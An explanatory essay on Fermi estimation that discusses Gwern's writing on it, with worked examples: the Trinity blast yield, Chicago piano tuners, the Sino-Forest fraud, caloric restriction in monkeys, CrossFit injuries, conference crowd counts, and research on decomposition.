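# Gwern's Fermi estimates and the case for rough numerical checks

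## What is a Fermi estimate, and what has Gwern written about it?

A Fermi estimate is a quick calculation of an unknown quantity from common knowledge and rough assumptions, meant to be accurate to within about a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi (1901–1954), who liked to set such problems for students. Fermi made the most famous Fermi estimate in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, at the Trinity test, the first explosion of a nuclear weapon.

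### The scraps of paper

Fermi stood at the base camp, about ten miles from the bomb, and the blast wave reached him about 40 seconds after the explosion. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he describes dropping small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the wave passed. There was no wind, so any sideways movement came from the blast. The paper shifted about 2½ meters, from which Fermi estimated that the explosion was equal to ten thousand tons of TNT.

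The official figure in 1945 was 18.6 kilotons (Hutterer 2022, *Revising Trinity*), and Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission raised it to 21 in 1963. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, analyzed thirteen samples of the glass that the fireball made from desert sand and proposed 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. The Department of Energy's official figure is still 21, according to the National Security Archive (2024), and Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, also treat 21 as the established total. So Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5, depending on which figure is right. That was accurate enough to be useful, since predictions by the project's scientists before the test had run from under 1 kiloton to 45, and some had wondered whether the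 device would work at all (Hutterer 2022).

Fermi never explained how to get from meters to kilotons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs a likely route:

1. Ten miles out, the part of the wave that pushes air outward would have been about 500 meters thick. At the speed of sound it takes roughly a second and a half to pass.
2. If the wind in it falls steadily from a peak to nothing, a shift of 2.5 meters in that time implies a peak speed of 3.4 meters per second.
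3. Air moving like that through a half-spherical shell 16 kilometers in radius and 500 meters thick, with allowance for the energy of compression and for the suction phase that follows, carries about 1.5 kilotons of energy.
4. By a formula that Los Alamos theorists had worked out in 1944, about 15% of the bomb's energy should remain in the blast wave by the time it is so weak. Dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives 10.

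The last number is the least certain. A numerical calculation from the early computing machines at Los Alamos put the share at about 1.6%, and with that figure the same scraps of paper would have given an impossible estimate of 90 kilotons. Katz also reads the 10 kilotons as a lower bound, because the bomb gave off part of its energy as heat and other radiation that never entered the blast. The estimate depended on the theory of blast waves, which was common knowledge at Los Alamos, although people often tell the story as a triumph of common sense over equipment.

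### Piano tuners in Chicago

The classroom example needs no physics. How many piano tuners work in Chicago? NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* starts from a population of about 3 million. With four people to a family, that makes 750,000 families, and if one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, gets through 1,000. Assume (the page leaves this step unsaid) that each piano needs one tuning a year, and the city has work for

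150,000 pianos × 1 tuning per piano per year ÷ 1,000 tunings per tuner per year = 150 tuners.

This is decomposition, which means splitting a quantity into parts that are easier to estimate, then multiplying or adding them. Sempere (2022) argues in *Introduction to Fermi estimates* that this is useful because the product of several guesses is sometimes more accurate than a single guess at the whole. Guesses that are too high partly offset guesses that are too low. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum grow only with the square root of the number of terms. If four guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4 (2 to the power √4). It would be wrong by a factor of 16 only if all four guesses missed in the same direction.

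Other people have answered the question with quite different inputs. The magazine Outlook Business printed a version from *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on prediction, and the broadcaster KQED published a shorter one.

| | NASA | Outlook Business | KQED |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Chicago | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pianos | 150,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 1,000 | 800 | 100 |
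| Piano tuners | 150 | 63 | 100 |

The answers are within a factor of 2.4 of one another and look about right, as far as anyone can check. The psychologist Daniel Levitin, whose version the book adapts, found 83 listings in the Chicago Yellow Pages, many of them duplicates. In *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 350 people were employed repairing or tuning instruments of every kind in the Chicago metropolitan area, which extends into Indiana and Wisconsin. That figure excludes the self-employed, so it is a loose check at best.

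But the agreement in the bottom row makes the method look a little more reliable than it is. KQED assumes a fifteenth as many pianos as NASA does, and tuners who do a tenth as much work, at two jobs a week. At least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong about the number of pianos, and at least one about how much tuners work, but the errors happen to cancel.

Errors this large also cancel out in the scientific literature. In 1995 the physicists Atkatz and Bragg estimated Trinity's yield at 13 kilotons from the radioactive cesium in a piece of the glass. Norman and colleagues point out that the 1995 calculation assumed the glass covered an area about eleven times too large. It also used a figure for cesium produced per fission that was about nine times too high for glass that formed within seconds. These errors pushed the answer in opposite directions, so correcting both hardly changes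 it.

Decomposition fails when a factor is no easier to guess than the answer. In *Fermi Estimates*, a beginner's guide, Muehlhauser (2013) tries to estimate how many new passenger cars Americans buy each year, starting from the number sold per dealership. He multiplies 15 cars a month by 12 months, 7.5 dealerships per town of at least 10,000 people, 300 such towns per county, and 2,500 counties. The product is just over a billion cars a year, for a country of 300 million people. The number of towns is far too high, since 300 towns of 10,000 people in each of 2,500 counties would hold 7.5 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time. Muehlhauser discards this answer and starts again from the US population. If a third of Americans own a car, and one owner in twenty bought a new one in the past year, sales come to 5 million. The true figure for 2009 was about 5.5 million.

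### Gwern's page

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer whose website covers subjects including AI, psychology, statistics, darknet markets and anime. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits Gwern with being among the first to see that language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, would keep improving as developers made them larger.

In *Fermi Calculation Examples*, Gwern makes the case for rough estimates in a few paragraphs and two footnotes. His most persuasive point is that these estimates take very little effort, so people can make them in many situations where nobody would carry out a proper study. A careful survey of Chicago's piano trade would be better than a rough calculation, but nobody is going to pay for the survey, and the usual alternative is no estimate at all.

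Gwern adds that the estimates "can be amazingly accurate", which describes the best cases. To test their accuracy fairly, someone has to make the estimates before looking up the answers, then publish the misses along with the hits. Muehlhauser did this with four questions. His estimates of car sales and of New York State's yearly spending on schools were both within 10% (for schools, he estimated $50 billion and the actual figure was about $53 billion). He estimated 6,000 deaths in passenger-jet crashes over twenty years, when the actual number was something like 14,600. He also estimated that users of the music site last.fm had played a certain song 250,000 times, when they had played it 2 million times. All four estimates are within a factor of ten, the last one only just, if we disregard the estimate of a billion cars. Four questions from one person don't establish a success rate, but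 they do suggest that the accuracy isn't only a result of which stories people choose to retell.

Gwern's third point is that nobody starts from total ignorance. "You always know something", Gwern writes, and what a person already believes limits the possible answers. Gwern shows this by starting with an absurdly high upper bound on the number of piano tuners in Chicago and lowering it. The number must be below 7 billion, because not everyone on Earth is a piano tuner, and below 300 million, the population of the United States. Chicago has only 2.6 million people, and piano tuners are rare, so the number must be far below 2.6 million.

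Gwern's footnote gives only upper bounds, which don't produce an estimate on their own. Muehlhauser adds a lower bound and takes the geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together. The ordinary average won't do, since it always lands close to the upper bound. For bounds of 2 and 400, the average is 201, a hundred times the lower bound, whereas the geometric mean is 28, about fourteen times the lower bound and a fourteenth of the upper. Suppose Chicago has at least 10 piano tuners and at most one per thousand residents, or 2,600. The geometric mean is 161, close to NASA's 150, though some of that closeness is luck, since a lower bound of 1 would give 51. Still, someone who knows nothing about how pianos are tuned can use this method, whereas decomposition would require them to estimate a tuner's daily workload.

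Gwern introduces Fermi problems as "like dimensional analysis for everything outside of physics", but qualifies the comparison in a footnote. Dimensional analysis is the physicist's practice of reasoning from units. Its simplest form, the dimension check, confirms that the units on both sides of a calculation match. In the piano example, multiplying pianos by tunings per piano per year gives tunings per year, and dividing by tunings per tuner per year leaves tuners, as it should. Anyone who multiplied at the last step would get 150 million in a meaningless unit, and could spot the mistake that way. But the units would still match if someone assumed that a tuner services 400 pianos a day. Gwern's footnote therefore says that dimensional analysis is much more like type-checking a program in a language such as Haskell. A type checker rejects a program that tries to multiply a number by a word,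 but it accepts any number, however implausible. The correction is a good one, because a dimension check tests the form of a calculation and a Fermi estimate is about the size of the result.

In *Droppings*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe calculates how long a person would have to lie outdoors, mouth open, before a bird's dropping fell in, and he writes out all the units. With 300 billion birds spread over the Earth, one dropping per bird per hour for 16 hours a day and a mouth of 15 square centimeters, the wait is 195 years. Munroe has to include a factor of one mouth per dropping to make the units cancel. Tracking units this pedantically can help prevent mistakes. Katz notes that the official history of Los Alamos gives the shift of Fermi's paper as 2½ feet. The energy in the blast is proportional to the square of the shift, so using feet instead of meters would have reduced the estimate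 from 10 kilotons to about 1.

Gwern is baffled by the common distaste for such estimates and recommends three authors to anyone who wants to get over it. Douglas Hofstadter's essay "On Number Numbness" (1982) is about most people's poor feel for large numbers, which makes a million and a billion sound much alike. Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* applies rough measurement to things in business that are supposedly intangible, and Sanjoy Mahajan's *Street-Fighting Mathematics* teaches educated guessing, starting with dimensional analysis. Gwern says readers can also teach themselves without these works, by asking what information is public, what they can compare the quantity with and what bounds they can put on it.

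Gwern's own examples cover a wide range of subjects. Gwern's *‘Fermi problems’ directory* and its attached bibliography include the profit margins on modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and the price of Girl Scout cookies compared with inflation. One estimate puts the cost of replacing every warhead in the US nuclear arsenal at more than $100 billion. Another is of how long it would take to read every book ever written if all of humanity started now. *The Warm Equation* also takes up the bird droppings, starting with 10 billion birds, the 8 million square kilometers of the continental United States, and the about 6% of the day that people spend outdoors. *Conference Fermi Problems* suggests ways to guess the size of a crowd from how often the same faces turn up.

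Rough calculation has two uses here. One is the sanity check, which tests whether a claim could be true, as when an investor asked where the timber company Sino-Forest could be processing all the wood it reported. The other is finding a number that nobody has published. A sanity check can often tolerate more error. An estimate of 5 million cars a year could be wrong by a factor of ten and still show that a claim of a billion is false. But for a wholesaler deciding how many tuning kits to ship to Chicago, the difference between 63 tuners and 150 could largely determine the answer.

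## How can a rough calculation show that a claim is wrong?

A claim is often easier to test through its consequences than directly. If a company sells as much wood as it reports, people have to cut, haul and process that wood, and others can see them doing it. The method is to choose a consequence that would be large and visible if the claim were true, estimate roughly how large, and look for it. Gwern gives two examples, a Chinese timber company and medical treatments claimed to extend life. In 2013 Gwern applied similar reasoning to injuries from a fitness program, with a less certain result.

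### Where was all the wood?

Sino-Forest, a company on the Toronto Stock Exchange, described itself as a leading operator of forest plantations in China. It raised about US$3 billion from investors between 2003 and 2010. On June 2, 2011, Muddy Waters (2011), a research firm that bets on companies' shares falling, published a report calling Sino-Forest a fraud. Ten days later, John Hempton, whose hedge fund also bet against the shares, set out a simpler test in Bronte Capital's *Sino Forests* (2011).

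Hempton had organized protests against logging in Australia as a young man, and knew the woodchip mill at Eden in New South Wales. The mill handles about a million tonnes a year, or roughly a million cubic meters, since wood is about as dense as water. Sino-Forest said it had sold 17 million cubic meters in the past year. That much wood would require 17 mills of that size near its land, or one 17 times as big. The company had promised to show investors its operations, and Hempton suggested that they ask to see the mills and count the trucks with a clicker.

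How many trucks should they have expected? A wood trader in Yunnan province told Muddy Waters that a small truck carries about 20 cubic meters and a large one 30. With large trucks,

17,000,000 m³ per year ÷ 365 days per year ÷ 30 m³ per truck ≈ 1,550 trucks per day.

If the trucks were small, about 2,330 would be needed each day. Depending on truck size, each of the 17 mills would receive 90 to 140 trucks a day, or one every 10 to 16 minutes around the clock. Someone counting trucks at a mill for an afternoon could have noticed if they weren't coming.

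Some of Hempton's readers objected to his calculation. One pointed out that a lot of timber goes into construction, flooring and furniture and never reaches a chip mill, though it would still need trucks. Another cited a United Nations figure of 250 million cubic meters for China's whole wood harvest in 2005, which would make Sino-Forest's 17 million about 7% of the total. Hempton had compared the 17 million with the world market for paper pulp, about 160 million cubic meters, which makes it look much stranger. Buyers of standing timber might also leave the trees uncut for years, although one reader reported that a Yunnan contract required buyers to harvest within 18 months.

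Hempton also found it implausible that so much wood could come from the 787,700 hectares that Sino-Forest managed. At the yields the company claimed for its Yunnan forests, 105 to 210 cubic meters per hectare, it would have had to cut between a tenth and a fifth of its land every year. That would be hard to keep up, but a company constantly buying new forest might manage it. The national total was suspicious but not impossible, and the calculation was useful mainly because it gave investors something to count.

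Muddy Waters had a stronger case because it examined a single sale. Sino-Forest reported selling $231.1 million of broadleaf timber from Yunnan in 2010 at an average of $102 per cubic meter, which implies a volume of 2.27 million cubic meters. (Muddy Waters gives the price in Chinese currency at one point, which would make the volume nearly seven times larger, but its calculation only works in dollars.) Sino-Forest's Yunnan operations were in Gengma County and the surrounding region of Lincang, which is 92% mountainous.

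Muddy Waters calculated that even overloaded trucks would have needed 65,000 to 90,000 trips to reach the nearest railway station, 200 kilometers away on winding roads. Over a year, that is one truck every six to eight minutes, which a two-lane road can carry, at least when there are no landslides. The logging quota is much stronger evidence against the sale. The local forestry bureau allowed 376,000 cubic meters of natural forest to be cut per year in all of Lincang, so this one sale would have used up six years of quota. The $231 million involved was also almost half of Gengma's total economic output for the year, which Muddy Waters' fieldworkers heard was $475 million. Muddy Waters acknowledged that someone could have cut the trees illegally, but that would have been a different serious problem for the company.

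The quota was good evidence partly because it didn't come from Sino-Forest. In *Risk management and sounding crazy* (2011), the post that Gwern links to, Hempton complains that the company's defenders judged it against data from the company itself or its associates. He argues that to find a fraud, an investor needs to compare the suspect numbers with something that is probably honest. Muddy Waters made the same mistake as the defenders when it put China's wood consumption at 420 million cubic meters, a figure Hempton traced to a consultancy whose numbers also appeared in Sino-Forest's annual report.

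The shares fell from C$18.21 to C$1.99 in under three weeks, but it took years to establish what had happened. A panel of the Ontario Securities Commission heard evidence for 188 days and ruled in 2017 that Sino-Forest's executives had committed fraud. According to the commission's *Reasons and Decision on Sanctions and Costs* (2018), the company added $231 million to its 2010 revenue by inventing sales contracts for timber in Gengma that it never sold. The amount, year and county match the sale that Muddy Waters had tested. Nobody could verify about 70% of the company's timber holdings, or about 70% of its revenue from 2007 to 2010.

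The courts agreed. Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, reports that in March 2018 an Ontario judge ordered the former chief executive, Allen Chan, to pay US$2.6 billion in damages and found that Sino-Forest didn't even have the documents needed to locate its standing timber. Another court upheld the regulator's findings in June 2019, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Court dismisses appeal by former Sino-Forest executives*. The Supreme Court of Canada (2020) refused to hear Chan's appeal in the damages case.

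Hempton's national total was not necessarily strong evidence. If 30% of the revenue was real and the volume of wood was proportional to revenue, then true sales were around 5 million cubic meters and the company exaggerated them about threefold. A rough comparison with the whole Chinese timber industry can't reliably detect an error of that size. The exaggeration was much easier to see in Gengma, where the entire sale was fictitious.

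### Do fewer people die?

Gwern thinks people can always ask whether a medical treatment reduces deaths from all causes. A treatment can prevent deaths from one disease and cause deaths from another, so counting only the deaths it is meant to prevent can be misleading. Researchers are also much more likely to misjudge what somebody died of than whether they died, and they can classify causes of death in ways that favor the treatment.

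Asking whether a treatment reduces total deaths can miss a real benefit that is too small to show up in the total. Suppose a disease causes 5% of deaths and a drug prevents half of them. Total deaths fall by only 2.5%, and a trial would have to be enormous to distinguish that from chance. The question is fairer when a treatment's supporters say it slows aging in general, because it should then reduce deaths from many causes.

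Supporters of caloric restriction do say this. Caloric restriction means eating much less than usual while still getting enough nutrients, and it lengthens life in a variety of species. Gwern suggests applying the question to this research, and a University of Wisconsin study of rhesus monkeys shows why. Ricki Colman and colleagues randomly assigned 76 monkeys to a normal or a restricted diet. *Caloric Restriction Linked to Slowed Aging in Monkeys* (2009) reports that by 2009, 37% of the monkeys on the normal diet had died of age-related causes, compared with 13% of those on the restricted diet. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 14 deaths against 5.

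The answer to Gwern's question was less impressive. Fewer of the dieting monkeys had died overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, the New York Times reported. The researchers had left out deaths they considered unrelated to aging. Some monkeys had died under the anesthetic given for blood samples, some from gastric bloat (which can strike at any age) and others from endometriosis. Some biologists thought this was reasonable. Steven Austad, an expert on aging at the University of Texas, objected that caloric restriction might have caused some of the deaths even if they seemed unrelated. For example, a thin monkey might cope worse with an anesthetic. If so, leaving out those deaths would make the diet look safer than it was.

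A rough calculation shows that the diet could have prevented a third of all deaths and the study would probably have missed it. If there were 38 monkeys in each group and half of the normally fed ones, 19 animals, had died, no more than about 10 of the dieting monkeys could have died for the difference to be statistically significant. The same calculation raises a doubt about the paper's headline figures, that 50% of the normally fed monkeys and 80% of the dieting ones were still alive. In groups of this size, a gap that wide would have been significant. The percentages presumably leave out the deaths that the researchers had excluded.

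In 2012 a second study made the treatment look worse. The US National Institute on Aging had been running it since 1987 with 121 monkeys, and the dieting animals ate 30% less than the others. Their weight, cholesterol and blood sugar improved, but neither the younger nor the older monkeys survived longer, according to *Requirements for essential micronutrients during caloric restriction and fasting*, a review of the research. In 2014 the Wisconsin team reported that, after several more years, its dieting monkeys did have fewer deaths from all causes.

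The two experiments had used different comparison groups. In Wisconsin, the researchers measured how much each dieting monkey ate when food was freely available, then cut that by 30%. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span* explains that at the National Institute on Aging, even the comparison group was on a diet designed to prevent obesity, and the dieting monkeys got 30% less than that. At age 17, the Wisconsin males weighed about 12% more than their counterparts. Most of the benefit may come from not overeating, in which case both groups in the second experiment received it. The two teams later analyzed their results together and concluded that caloric restriction improves the monkeys' health and survival (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017, *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys*).

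In 2009, Gwern's question would have exposed a gap in the evidence. Anyone who took that gap as a refutation would probably have been wrong, at least about monkeys that would otherwise eat as much as they liked.

### CrossFit and muscle breakdown

Rhabdomyolysis is a sometimes fatal breakdown of muscle that can follow severe overexertion. In 2013 an article called it the "dirty little secret" of CrossFit, a popular high-intensity exercise program. When a reader objected in an online discussion that the evidence for this was only anecdotal, Gwern replied that anecdotes can be quite good evidence about very rare events. If something supposedly happens to one person in a billion, and somebody has met three such people, either the figure is wrong or something odd is going on.

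Gwern starts the estimate with a base rate, which is how common something is in a comparison group, before considering the details of the particular case.

1. US hospitals reported 26,000 cases of rhabdomyolysis in 1995, when the population was about 263 million. That is a base rate of 9.9 cases per 100,000 people per year.
2. Gwern followed the links in the article and counted the specific cases on seven pages. One page mentioned "as many as six", which Gwern cut to five in case of overlap, and another mentioned "a few", which Gwern counted as two. The total was 15.
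3. About 138,000 people had registered for CrossFit's 2013 online competition. Gwern guessed that half of all participants hadn't bothered, and rounded the total up to 300,000. CrossFit had 6,100 affiliated gyms, so this meant about 50 people per gym, which seemed reasonable.
4. If participation grew in a straight line from one person in 2000 to 300,000 in 2013, the average was 150,000. Over 13 years, with each person staying for one year, that makes 1.95 million participants.
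5. At the base rate, 1.95 million participants would have had 193 cases.

Gwern concludes that CrossFit looks unsafe, even though 15 cases is far below 193. If CrossFitters had only the ordinary risk, seven web pages would have contained 8% of all the cases that had ever occurred among them. Gwern didn't find that plausible and inferred that there must be many more cases. To show an increased risk by the usual statistical test, though, Gwern would have needed 221 cases, 206 more than the pages contained.

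The one-year stay, which Gwern calls "completely arbitrary", matters less than it seems to. The base rate is per person per year, so the estimate depends on the total number of years people spent doing CrossFit. If everyone stayed for two years, there would be half as many people but the same total. The assumption of straight-line growth matters more. If participation doubled every year until it reached 300,000, the total would be only about 600,000 years, with 59 expected cases. Finding 15 of those 59 would be even more surprising, which helps Gwern's argument.

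The article cited a study that put the annual rate at 0.06%, or 60 per 100,000, six times Gwern's figure. (A reader in the discussion misread this as 6 per 100,000.) At 60 per 100,000, there would be 1,170 expected cases, and finding 15 of them would be unremarkable.

The argument depends on the share of all cases that appeared on those seven pages, which Gwern never estimates. With Gwern's inputs, CrossFit is riskier than ordinary life only if that share was below 8%. The share may well be that low, since most people treated for an injury don't write about it online. But Gwern found the pages through an article about this danger, whose author had gone looking for cases, so they weren't a random sample. Some of the cases could also have been too mild to reach a hospital, whereas the base rate comes from hospital reports.

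Gwern expected the complaint that some cases might be counted twice, and answered that a few more discussion threads would probably supply extra ones, "so let's just call it even." The reader who had asked for better evidence conceded that CrossFitters probably did have more rhabdomyolysis, but argued that the general population was the wrong comparison, since hard exercise causes injuries and swimmers drown more often than people who stay out of the water. Gwern replied that CrossFit can't be the only way to work out hard, so the risk is still a reason to consider the alternatives, and that the risk of drowning may just be a reason to choose another hobby. This is a sensible reply, but the estimate doesn't help people choose an alternative. They would need the rate among rowers or weightlifters, and another reader pointed out that nobody in the discussion had that data. When a reader asked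 whether to give up CrossFit, Gwern answered "Haha no way", having never heard of CrossFit or rhabdomyolysis before that discussion.

*The nature and prevalence of injury during CrossFit training* (November 2013) found no cases of rhabdomyolysis, but this is very weak evidence against Gwern because the survey had only 132 responses, collected through CrossFit forums. At Gwern's base rate, 132 people would have about 0.013 cases a year between them, so the survey would probably have found none even if CrossFit multiplied the risk by ten. People who had quit after a hospital stay were also less likely to be reading the forums. The survey is more informative about common injuries, such as sore shoulders. Ninety-seven people had injured themselves, at a rate of 3.1 injuries per 1,000 hours of training, which is similar to the rate in Olympic weightlifting.

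### Comparing the mismatch with the error

One way to judge a check is to ask how wrong the inputs would have to be for the claim to be true. In the Gengma case, they would have to be off by a factor of six. The volume of timber was derived from Sino-Forest's own accounts and the quota came from the forestry bureau, so neither was likely to be wrong by even a factor of two. In the CrossFit estimate, changing the base rate or the pattern of growth moves the crucial share of cases from 8% to as little as 1% or as much as 25%. Errors in several inputs can partly cancel, but this gives little assurance when nobody has estimated the most important input.

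When the mismatch is no larger than the error, more careful arithmetic doesn't help, and someone has to get better data. For Sino-Forest, that meant counting at the mills with a clicker. For the monkeys, it meant waiting until more of them had died.

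## How well can rough methods find a number nobody has published?

A sanity check tests an existing claim, but often nobody has published the number that someone wants to know. In a 2025 post, Gwern describes attending a conference without knowing how many people were there. "Too lazy to ask the organizers", Gwern thought about how to estimate the attendance from inside the building.

Gwern sets three requirements for the methods. They can't need special equipment, such as aerial footage or software that detects phones on the WiFi. They can't have error bars too wide to be useful, which rules out judging the crowd by how hot the venue gets. And they have to estimate the number of people at the conference, not some other population, such as the people the observer happened to see.

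### Counting a crowd from inside it

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count wild animals. In Gwern's version, an attendee walks down a hallway in the morning and again in the afternoon, sees 100 people each time, and sees 10 of them twice. If a tenth of the afternoon crowd was also there in the morning, the morning crowd was probably about a tenth of the whole conference:

100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000 people.

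Ten repeats is a small count, so chance can shift the estimate substantially. Seven repeats would give 1,430 people, and 13 would give 770. A bigger problem is that the formula treats everyone as equally likely to be in the hallway. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attendees are regulars who spend 30% of their time there, and the other 800 spend 5%. The observer still sees about 100 people on each walk (60 regulars and 40 others), but about 20 of them will be repeats, nearly all regulars. The estimate is then 500, half the true number. Forgetting faces raises the estimate instead, doubling it if the observer misses half of the repeats.

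Staff at an event are easier to count than attendees because there are fewer of them, and attendance can be estimated by multiplying. Gwern found that events tend to have one staff member for every 50 to 100 attendees, so 15 staff would imply 750 to 1,500 attendees. The estimate depends on whether caterers, volunteers and security guards count as staff.

Little's law comes from the study of queues. Over the long run, the average number of people present equals the rate at which they arrive times the average length of their stay. If 120 people an hour enter a room and each stays half an hour, it will hold 60 people on average.

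Gwern's example of how to use the law is wrong. It tells the reader to count the people in a room, multiply by how long they stay on average, and add up the results for all the rooms. A dimension check exposes the mistake: 60 people times half an hour is 30 person-hours, which isn't a number of people. The arrival rate is the headcount divided by the stay, and multiplying that by the hours the room is open gives the total:

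60 people ÷ 0.5 hours × 8 hours = 960 visits.

Even this counts visits, not people, so it doesn't meet Gwern's last requirement. If the average attendee comes in twice, only 480 people used the room, and adding up several rooms would count many of them again. Counting at the registration desk, which Gwern also suggests, avoids this problem because each person registers once. If 30 people are in line and the wait is six minutes, the desk handles five people a minute. At that rate it would register 900 people in three hours, though the rate during a morning rush may not last that long.

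Gwern's "Garbage Index" contains a similar mistake. To estimate attendance at a conference, the observer notes what fraction of people have a coffee cup, counts the cups in the trash, and multiplies the count by the fraction. If one in ten people has a cup and there are 100 cups in the trash, this gives 10 people, but the observer should divide, which gives 1,000. Checking the units reveals this mistake only if the observer writes the fraction as 0.1 cups per person.

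Suppose the hallway method gives 1,000 people, the staff ratio 750 to 1,500, and the registration desk 900. Trying another method is usually a better use of an extra hour than walking down the hallway ten more times. More walks would reduce the effect of chance, but the estimate would still be too low because the regulars would be there every time. The staff ratio can be wrong too, but it doesn't depend on how often each person uses the hallway, so the two methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

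This works only if the methods are independent. Someone who counts the staff by capture-recapture in the same hallway may repeat the original error. Agreement can also be luck, as it partly was for the piano tuners. Disagreement is also useful because it shows that at least one method has failed, as when Muehlhauser's two estimates of car sales differed by a factor of 200.

### When do errors cancel?

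Errors can also cancel within a single estimate, by the square-root rule that applied to the piano tuners. If five factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5), not 32.

The combined error is much larger if the individual errors tend to go in the same direction. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two factors that are both 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high. With five such factors, the product would be about 150% too high. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the exponent in the earlier calculation rises from √5 to √15, and five factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 give a product that is uncertain by a factor of about 15.

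The error from leaving out a factor doesn't cancel out either. Gwern suggests that the number of coffees at the morning break equals the number of attendees, but also quotes advice to caterers that about 60% of people will have a hot drink in the morning. If each of them has one cup, 600 cups mean 1,000 attendees, and equating cups with attendees would miss 400 people however accurately the cups were counted.

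Muehlhauser warns in *Fermi Estimates* that some relations aren't proportional. One motorcycle can carry one person down a highway at 60 miles per hour, and 30 can carry 30 people, but 10,000 will cause a traffic jam. Errors in an exponent can be even worse, which matters for Gwern's estimate of the computing power AI would need.

### Does decomposition improve estimates?

Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly gave 151 students either a direct question or the same question in parts. For example, some students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969 (the answer is 1.8 billion), while others estimated parts of the problem, such as the population, the percentage who smoked, how much they smoked, and how many cigarettes there are in a pound.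 The researchers measured each error as a ratio, so if the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5.

Three groups of students received slightly different instructions. For tobacco, the median direct estimate was off by a factor of 103, 18 or 9, depending on the group, while the median decomposed estimate was off by a factor of 2.1, 7.4 or 5.7. Over all five questions, decomposition did better in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and was barely worse in one. Decomposition made little difference for the number of American families, which students could already guess to within about 40%.

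The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had written to win a rock concert for their school. The answer was 66.5 million, and even the decomposed estimates were typically off by a factor of 150 or more. The published article gave the answer as 66.5 billion, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers repeated this figure without question. If the area had about 300,000 high-school students, 66.5 billion postcards would mean each student wrote more than 200,000 by hand.

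In 1988 MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran a similar experiment with 16 problems, and MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalyzed the results. Six problems had answers of at least 10 million and drew widely varying guesses. For these, the average direct estimate was off by a factor of 99 and the average decomposed estimate by a factor of 3. For five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, decomposition was slightly worse (off by a factor of 2.3, against 1.8 for direct estimates). An average off by a factor of 99 means people were making the same mistake, so asking more of them would not have helped.

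MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. The table gives the typical factor by which people's estimates were wrong.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
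| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in 1933 or 1993 (the paper prints 1993) | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17 | 10 |
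| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4,243,000,000 | 46 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain on the large numbers, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead shows that decomposition reduced the error by a factor of 1.7 to 6.6 on the middle two of the six problems, which is still a good result.

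The estimate of the number of Argentine immigrants went wrong because people had to start from the US population, which they typically misjudged by a factor of about 2, and then guess a very small share of it. The parts were no easier to guess than the answer, and the errors in them weren't independent. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or more, and only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. It also suggests decomposing the same problem in several ways and combining the results.

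By this standard, the number of piano tuners in Chicago is a poor example of when decomposition helps. The answer is probably a few hundred at most, and the usual method starts from a population of millions, much like the failed estimate of immigrants. Someone who has no idea how many tuners there are may still do better by decomposing, but the experiments give little reason to expect it.

The researchers in these experiments also wrote the decompositions, whereas people making a Fermi estimate usually have to write their own. Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to write their own, and those students did worse on both questions than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the groups were too small to show much. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) showed people a wrong figure and asked whether it was too high or too low, which is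 close to a sanity check. After a lesson in decomposition, most people could write one, but their share of correct answers rose only from 65% to 69%. A wrong fact in the decomposition could seriously bias the result.

### Estimates by language models

A language model can break an estimate into parts in seconds. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 downloadable models. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers were within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

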